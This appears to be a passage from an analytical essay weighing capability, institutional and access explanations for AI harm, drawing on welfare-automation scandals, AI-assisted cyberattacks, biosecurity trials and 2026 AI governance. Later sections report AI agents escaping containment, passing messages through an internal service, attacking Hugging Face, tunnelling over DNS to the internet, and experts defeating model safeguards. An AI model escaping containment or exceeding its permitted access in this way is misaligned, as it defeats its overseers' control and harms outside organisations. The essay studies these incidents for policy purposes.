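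The government ended the harm from Robodebt without having to improve the software. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

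### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials considered dual nationality a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The model influenced whom officials suspected, but it didn't set the penalties. The law made parents responsible for supplying information that was easy to get wrong, and officials treated small mistakes as fraud. DutchNews (2023) gives the example of parents who failed to send supporting documents on time. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

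One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal. Courts may have removed some of these children for other reasons.

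*Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and justice"), the 2024 report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blamed all three branches of government. Administrative judges knew the policy was having devastating results and failed to protect people from it. Some of the faults in the law had existed for almost two decades. Agencies justified spending on fraud control by the money they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

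The inquiry's findings fit poorly with Sen's argument that elections and a free press protect people. Dutch MPs passed the laws, and both MPs and journalists pushed for tougher action against fraud. Plümper and Neumayer's theory of famine fits better, because they argue that an elected government can gain votes by letting a minority suffer. Dutch politicians answered to voters in general, but the accused parents were a small share of those voters and had little power to hold anyone accountable for the mistake.

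The highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021. But in 2024 the inquiry found that the underlying patterns were still in place and that more scandals could follow.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud and set their penalties, in most cases without any human involvement.

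The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Grant Bauserman, who had received unemployment benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency accused him of deliberately misleading it or hiding information, and told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It later reviewed the information he had sent, declared its accusations "null and void", and returned the money.

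Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records pointing to a fault in how the $47 million system imported information, which meant it often accused people based on incomplete data. The agency also averaged wages over a three-month quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the well-known 93 per cent error rate, which comes from a review of only some of the cases. The state's final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) divides these findings by how the unemployment agency had reached its decision.

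| Who decided | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures imply that the state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70 per cent. In most of these cases, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

The appeals system appeared strained while MiDAS was still making decisions. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. That August, the agency began requiring trained staff to make every fraud decision. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the settlement of a federal lawsuit made this and other changes formal commitments. But the state's Supreme Court did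 not rule until 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state.

### The same software with and without a check

The same software started every case, so the table comes close to holding capability fixed. The reversal rate was almost twice as high when nobody checked the result. However, the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. If it tended to send them the cases with stronger evidence, those cases would have contained fewer mistakes whatever the investigators did.

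Human review also did less than its supporters might hope. The state later reversed more than four in ten findings in which investigators had been involved, partly because people who follow a bad rule will repeat many of the computer's mistakes. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that one such rule, averaging wages, accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in a batch of cases involving staff.

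Averaging also allows a rough comparison between two legal systems. The US Department of Labor, an authority outside the Michigan agency, disallowed the practice itself, while Australian tribunals kept rejecting averaging one case at a time. Michigan's computer-only decisions lasted less than two years, and Robodebt lasted about four. The institutional explanation would predict this difference, but two cases are only suggestive, and the schemes differed in many other ways.

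The agency kept using MiDAS after the scandal, but ended the automatic accusations years before it replaced the system. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which its designers had built to run without human oversight.

### Whether arithmetic counts as AI

Supporters of the capability-growth explanation can object that these cases have little to do with AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. More capable software might even have done less harm, because it could have detected the error of treating a person's average income over a year as their actual income in a particular fortnight.

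The objection is right about the software, but these schemes still provide some real evidence of how much harm weak systems do under failed institutions. The earlier table of invented scores needed an estimate of that harm. In Australia alone, simple software produced false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. Automation contributed, since preparing that many accusations by hand would take an enormous staff, but computers had been able to do this kind of work for decades.

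Better software might not have helped the victims. A department that wanted to recover as much money as possible could have used it to find more people to pursue. The outcome would have depended on whether officials used the software to calculate debts accurately or to maximize them, and on who could object.

The access explanation also fits these cases at a small scale. State benefits are part of a person's entitlement in Sen's sense, and people lost theirs in rich places that could afford to pay. But they lost money because a government wrongly accused them, not because a machine replaced their paid work.

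All three scandals happened in places with elections, courts and a free press. A general score for the quality of national institutions would probably not have predicted them, just as food per head did not predict many famines. It would have been more useful to ask, before each scheme began, whether an accused person could get a hearing before the government took any money. In Michigan, the claimants who sued alleged that they could not get one.

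### Attacks that used newer abilities

Cyberattacks offer better evidence for the capability-growth explanation, because AI systems can now do work that recently needed a skilled person. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, which limited how much the attackers could rely on it.

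The attackers deceived the model about the work's purpose, so its safeguards failed, and nobody outside the company could have enforced better ones. But the attack ran mostly by itself, which required a model that could carry out long technical tasks. A 2022 chatbot could not have done this, even if its safeguards had failed in the same way.

Attackers have also become faster. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), by the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, cites a case that Google disclosed in September 2026. An intruder used AI to plan, build and carry out a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours.

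Tests of AI models support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The rules and tasks stay the same while the models change, so the results are good evidence that ability has grown. They don't measure harm, because nobody defends the test systems as a bank would defend its own.

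The International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, concluded that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their operations. But the panel was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. If both sides improve equally, capability could grow quickly while losses hardly change.

### The Binance theft

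The largest theft of the period is harder to interpret. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that US investigators blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denied the accusation.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports the company's own account of the attack. The attackers first compromised an engineer's computer in June. Binance noticed and replaced it, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, someone posing as a project director at a fake company contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI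 tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they emptied five of the exchange's wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes and moved on to others. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

Some commentators saw the hack as a warning about AI capability. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called it the start of a terrifying new era and expected AI to make such attacks much worse. Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, spoke of three or four crypto hacks a day as AI helps attackers.

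Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed about what was new in the Binance hack. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The other steps were familiar, and he said "None of it required a model". He blamed, among other things, a permission that gave too much access.

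Segal also described a problem that would exist with any technology. An engineer who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job. He said he had no evidence that this happened at Binance. Chinese officials who hid bad harvests had a similar motive. Segal proposed that companies promise in advance not to punish staff who come forward.

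Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious behaviour on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Still, his account matches the published facts better than the claim that powerful AI made the theft possible. Lee thinks the attackers probably used AI tools of their own, but says nobody has confirmed this. The published account also does not describe exactly what Binance's tool did, so it's impossible to tell whether the theft would have failed without the tool.

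The case could still fit both explanations. Companies are tempted to give AI tools more access as the tools become more capable. Lee argues that a company must then decide how much of its authority to delegate, and must be able to take it back. If the internal tool was essential to the theft, the theft required both an AI capable enough for Binance to use and Binance's failure to protect the tool well.

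### Help with biological work

Evidence on biological misuse mostly concerns what people might be able to do with AI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In one Anthropic trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The International AI Safety Report notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

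A good plan does not guarantee successful laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt a series of virology-related laboratory tasks using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

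Random assignment makes this a much fairer comparison than anything in the cybersecurity record. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' estimate for a typical task ranged from AI slightly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it. The result is a good reason to doubt that the mid-2025 models used in the trial gave beginners the skills of biologists, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

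Other tests keep capability nearly fixed and change the safeguards. The Esvelt experiment that Nielsen cites did this by removing an open model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute tried to defeat the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. Companies can therefore make misuse much harder without making a model less capable. But the institute still defeated both sets of safeguards, and somebody may remove an open model's safeguards.

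These studies are hard to compare with Robodebt because they recorded no harm and measured only one condition for a future disaster, while the welfare inquiries measured past damage. In biology, the capability-growth explanation is supported by evidence of growing ability and some evidence that this ability may matter, but there is no body of recorded harm for it to explain.

### Why counting incidents doesn't help

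It might seem better to collect thousands of AI incidents and see whether they rise with capability. But the number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported

The invented figures below show how this can mislead.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harmful incidents per million uses | 100 | 50 |
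| Harmful incidents | 100 | 500 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 100 |

A database could show harm rising with capability even if better systems were safer to use, because people use AI more as it becomes more capable and journalists pay more attention to it. Suppose use grows tenfold, each use becomes half as dangerous, and press coverage doubles the share of incidents that are recorded. Actual harm would rise fivefold and recorded incidents tenfold. The added harm would come from wider use rather than more dangerous systems.

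Better institutions can also make the record look worse. Suppose two countries suffer the same harm, but courts and reporters expose half of it in the first and a twentieth in the second. The first country would have ten times as many recorded incidents. Famine researchers face this problem when governments obstruct the collection of data on hunger. The three welfare scandals are well documented because parliaments, courts and commissions eventually investigated them, and an unaccountable government could run a similar scheme and leave little record. This bias would hide some of the strongest evidence for the institutional explanation.

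Near misses are even less likely to appear in the record. A company that stops an attack or catches a dangerous model before release usually has little to gain from saying so. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Binance announced the 57 suspected North Korean threats it had stopped in 2026 only after the hackers had succeeded. Without records of near misses, researchers can't tell whether there were few disasters because the systems were weak or because somebody intervened in time.

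News coverage can also be an odd source of evidence about harm, because some of it reports harm that was prevented. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), a page on the OECD's incident monitor, summarises reports that the company's AI had prevented 22.9 million scam attempts. Whatever label the monitor finally gave this story, a simple count of its pages would include some good news.

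A database's definition of AI could also determine which explanation its records seem to confirm, even before anyone analyses the cases. A database that includes Robodebt will contain a lot of harm from simple software and weak accountability. If only recent AI models are included, that harm will be left out, and most of the cases will necessarily involve newer capabilities.

Databases of possible risks avoid some of these problems but can't replace a record of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and classifies them partly by whether a human or an AI system causes them. About a fifth fit neither category, because the cause was unclear or involved both. Slattery and colleagues note that the original frameworks rarely explained how human decisions and AI behaviour interact. Counting these entries would measure what researchers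 write about, and even a perfect count would leave out this interaction, which matters most.

The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the totals. For wrongful accusations and lost income, they favour the institutional explanation, because simple software caused the harm and rule changes ended it. For cyberattacks, new capability has clearly changed what attackers can do, but the public record doesn't show how much of their success depends on it. These judgements apply to harms of the size recorded so far and can't be extended to a catastrophe, for the reasons that nuclear winter illustrates. In the largest recorded cases, hundreds of thousands of people lost money or billions of dollars in assets were stolen.

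## Whether institutions can keep pace with capability growth

The software in the welfare scandals barely changed, so it was fairly easy to separate the effects of weak accountability from those of growing capability. This is harder at the companies that build the most capable AI, where accountability and capability both change every few months and each affects the other.

### How each cause feeds the other

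More capable AI can weaken oversight by doing more than people can check. When OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it had 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this as one reason for strict controls on research. Another reason is that models take vast numbers of actions in training that nobody reviews individually. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some way to change the outcome. Of these, faster systems mainly reduce the time available.

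Companies also use their best models internally, where outsiders can't see them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it. This problem could grow as models become more capable, because a model that is good at AI research is valuable to its developer even if no customer uses it.

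Commercial success gives AI companies more money for lobbying, but lobbying doesn't always get them what they want. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on the Trump administration's hands-off approach. By June 2026 the administration was proposing to vet AI models, and some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for common transparency rules, tests before release and help in pacing development. A company gives up little by making such requests before a law is drafted, and it may lobby over the details once drafting begins.

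Dependence on AI may be harder to reverse than a bad law. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation that relies on AI for an essential service can keep the authority to turn the AI off but have no acceptable way to continue the service without it. Safety work could also come to depend on AI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This might let control grow along with capability, an advantage that regulators of aircraft and reactors never had. But the models used for defence may have the same flaws as the models they defend against.

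Weak institutions can also speed up capability. In the earlier example of two developers, both cut testing because nobody fined them for it. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, describes a similar incentive across the whole economy. Let A be the stock of dangerous capability, D the stock of defensive capacity and P the probability of extinction:

P = f(A, D)

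P rises with A and falls with D. A company that increases A gets profits or a strategic advantage, but much of the benefit of increasing D goes to the company's rivals and to people not yet born, who can't pay for it. Private investment therefore favours A. The lecture is about extinction, but the incentive would be much the same for a disaster that killed a million people.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants all leading developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the safety check.

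Existing law may obstruct such an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, and a joint slowdown would be that kind of agreement, whatever its purpose.

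With each cause feeding the other, dividing the blame between them is even harder than in the earlier table of invented scores.

### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a *capability–control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do in a particular deployment at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. Institutions can improve every year and still fall behind, for example if C_AI doubles each year while C_control grows by 50%.

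| Year | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 3 | 80 | 67.5 | +12.5 |

In year 3, control is more than three times as strong as it was at the start, and it is no longer enough.

With steady growth, the time until capability overtakes control has a simple formula. If control starts out m times as large as capability, capability grows by a factor g each year and control by a factor h, then:

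T = ln(m) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

In the table m is 2, g is 2 and h is 1.5, so T is about 2.4 years. Doubling the head start to 4 would double the time to 4.8 years. Raising the growth of control from 50 to 80 per cent a year would lengthen it to 6.6 years, and slowing the growth of capability from 100 to 60 per cent would lengthen it to almost 11. If control grew at least as fast as capability, capability would never overtake it.

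There is no agreed scale for capability or control, so these numbers illustrate the logic and are not predictions. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that keeping pace with capability is not enough if the safeguards were inadequate to begin with.

They treat delay as a separate problem. Let τ_capability be the typical time between important changes to a system, and τ_response the time needed to assess a change and respond to it adequately. Trouble becomes likely when

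τ_capability < τ_response

and developers keep going anyway. But a developer can postpone the next change until the response is ready. And since C_AI describes a particular deployment, cutting off a model's internet access reduces it without making the model any less intelligent.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The best reason to expect institutions to keep up is that they have done so before. Sienicki and Sienicki list aviation, nuclear energy and medicine among the fields that developed effective ways to manage their hazards, and they consider this a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of catastrophe.

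In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the American government set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. NASA runs it because pilots might not confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has since become far safer, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

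After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies created an institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants. They had a selfish reason to be strict, because another accident at one plant could have led the government to close them all. No American power reactor has melted down since. But the institute had no authority over foreign plants such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, and AI developers also work in several countries.

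Medicine has the most encouraging example. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, used that requirement to hold up thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The law came too late for the victims of 1937, but it protected most Americans from thalidomide.

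A new drug can't go on general sale until regulators approve it, so they don't have to work as fast as chemists. In the notation above, the law makes τ_capability at least as long as τ_response. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring developers to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, before going further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs continues. It also concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

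These fields also had time to learn, because each accident killed a limited number of people and designs changed slowly. Even then, warnings don't guarantee that institutions learn. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika came before Covid-19, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and tests.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software components. They also reached the internet through it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part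 in the attack. The service crashed on 4 July and OpenAI began a security response the next day, but according to Kahn, it only discovered the agents' attack on Hugging Face on 20 July.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Until then, it had not monitored all the training and research in which models could use tools. Under the new rules, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which a competitor that skipped monitoring would save.

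The new rules soon faced a test. On 20 September, OpenAI gave an agent a search task to perform on a stored copy of the web. The agent found that it could still use the Domain Name System, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet, but had correctly assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

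The alert came within 15 minutes, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it. That was five times as long as the August rules gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks on internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's new precautions. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The output also stops if the central system fails.

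This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In September the run continued for hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI's monitoring is now meant to halt the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. An automatic shutdown also failed in September, so the new one will be convincing only after repeated tests.

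OpenAI and Anthropic both have this problem. TechSpot also reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### The government steps in

In 2026 the American government showed that it could act much faster than a law takes to pass. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a system that amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

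By July the White House was also deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

Two articles on the legal website Just Security criticised the June order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it gave officials broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Both criticisms can be right, because a scheme that is voluntary on paper is unreliable for companies if officials can withdraw their products without following published rules, and for the public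 if officials are free to do nothing.

In October the framework was still unpublished. Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether companies could still share models with other governments. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose the framework. The government could stop a model, but outsiders could not judge whether it stopped the right ones for good reasons. The officials who set grain quotas in China and Ukraine also had plenty of power and did not have to answer for how they used it.

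Export controls have a technical limit too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its *weights*, the numbers that make it work. A government can make a company withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who would sound the alarm

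Sen argues that a free press and elections prevent famine because the press spreads bad news and voters can punish governments that ignore it. Bad news about AI could come from several sources, but there are fewer ways to punish anyone who ignores it.

AI companies are the main source of information about their own safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Any employee can now propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree. This is more openness than the law requires in many industries, and an outside expert told Scientific American that some companies may not have been as forthcoming. But the people who decide work for the company that the news would embarrass. In June, an OpenAI agent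 bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September.

Outsiders have found some incidents. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI did not respond to questions about it. Transluce also reported an attempt to break into a US Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt and the department found no sign of a breach. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to carry out attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. After the Hugging Face attack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published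 their own investigations. Such investigators can do some of the work that reporters do in a famine, but they often need the company's permission to see the most important records.

Laws could make disclosure less dependent on goodwill. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They also may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

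But SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report it. Like near misses in aviation, such incidents are worth reporting because they can reveal dangers before anyone is hurt.

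New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but was not due to take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine them in August 2026.

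The size of the penalty also matters, because in the example of two developers, a fine worked only if it exceeded what a company gained by cutting its testing. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. The European limit for these models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

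OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest sign that these laws have changed conduct. It sets out how the company assesses the risks that the Californian and European laws cover, and it applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around oversight. The change is modest, since the leading developers had published voluntary safety frameworks before either law applied, but a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework. OpenAI attributed its pauses to the incidents and to what its next model might be able to do, and did not mention a legal duty in either explanation.

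International commitments are even weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

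Employees can warn the public when their companies don't. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken", and reports that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

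Their warnings deserve weight because both gave up influential jobs to make them. But the warnings are still opinions about how the companies behave, and an outsider can't check them without the records they left behind. Resigning also has a drawback for safety. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they all left, the companies might find it harder to recruit, but fewer people inside would notice the next incident or propose publishing it.

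### Working or late

OpenAI's monitoring improved during 2026. In July, more than two weeks passed between the crash of an internal service and the discovery of the attack. In September, an alert came after 15 minutes, and a public report followed within a week. The company also stopped its most valuable work twice, though no law required it to.

But detection times exist only for detected incidents, so the figures would omit any agent that escaped without setting off an alarm. Transluce's findings suggest that some agents may have escaped this way. Safeguards were also repeatedly introduced after the failures they would have prevented. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, and closed the gap in its network after an agent had used it. The escape in September came eleven weeks after the crash in July. If time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the length of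 the tasks that the best models could do would have grown by about 60 per cent in that time.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. He objects that developers now expect their models to misbehave and respond only when the misbehavior causes practical trouble for a planned use. If models will break their instructions to finish a task, closing one escape route at a time leaves them just as likely to look for another.

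On balance, control of the agents in 2026 came late but improved within months, whereas aviation and medicine often took years. The delay was tolerable because the agents compromised accounts and websites rather than anything people's lives depended on, and because staff could still turn them off. A similar delay would be unacceptable with a system that could do irreversible harm in two and a half hours.

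The companies also controlled most of the process. OpenAI decided when to pause, what to publish and when the fix was good enough to resume. It acted responsibly, but accountability would require someone outside the company to be able to insist on such behaviour. The American government did insist in June, but five months later it still would not publish the rules it was using.

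## What each explanation predicts, and what it recommends

OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions in both July and September 2026. Someone could blame capability and say that weaker agents would not have found a way out, or blame institutions and say that the company extended its monitoring only after the first escape. Events like these can settle the argument only if the explanations make different predictions beforehand. Few supporters of any explanation have listed their predictions, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

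| | Capability growth | Institutional | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does harm rise? | After AI gains a dangerous ability | After competition grows or oversight weakens | After people lose income or political influence |
| Where does it strike first? | Where the most capable systems are in use | Where nobody has to answer for mistakes | Where people live on wages that AI can replace |
| Who suffers? | Almost anyone, rich or poor | People with little power to complain | People who own little and whom the government can ignore |
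| What warning appears? | Tests reveal new abilities, perhaps before any harm | Companies and officials dismiss complaints and near misses | Household incomes fall while output grows |
| Do equally capable systems do equal harm under different rules? | Nearly, once they are capable enough | No | No, because rules decide who gets the income and power |
| Does total harm rise as people use AI more? (shared) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
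| Is highly capable AI under failed institutions the worst combination? (shared) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the same for all three explanations, so they can't be used to test between them. Opposing camps can share a surprising number of predictions. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In July 2025, one of its authors attended a workshop with Kapoor, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that they failed to find them.

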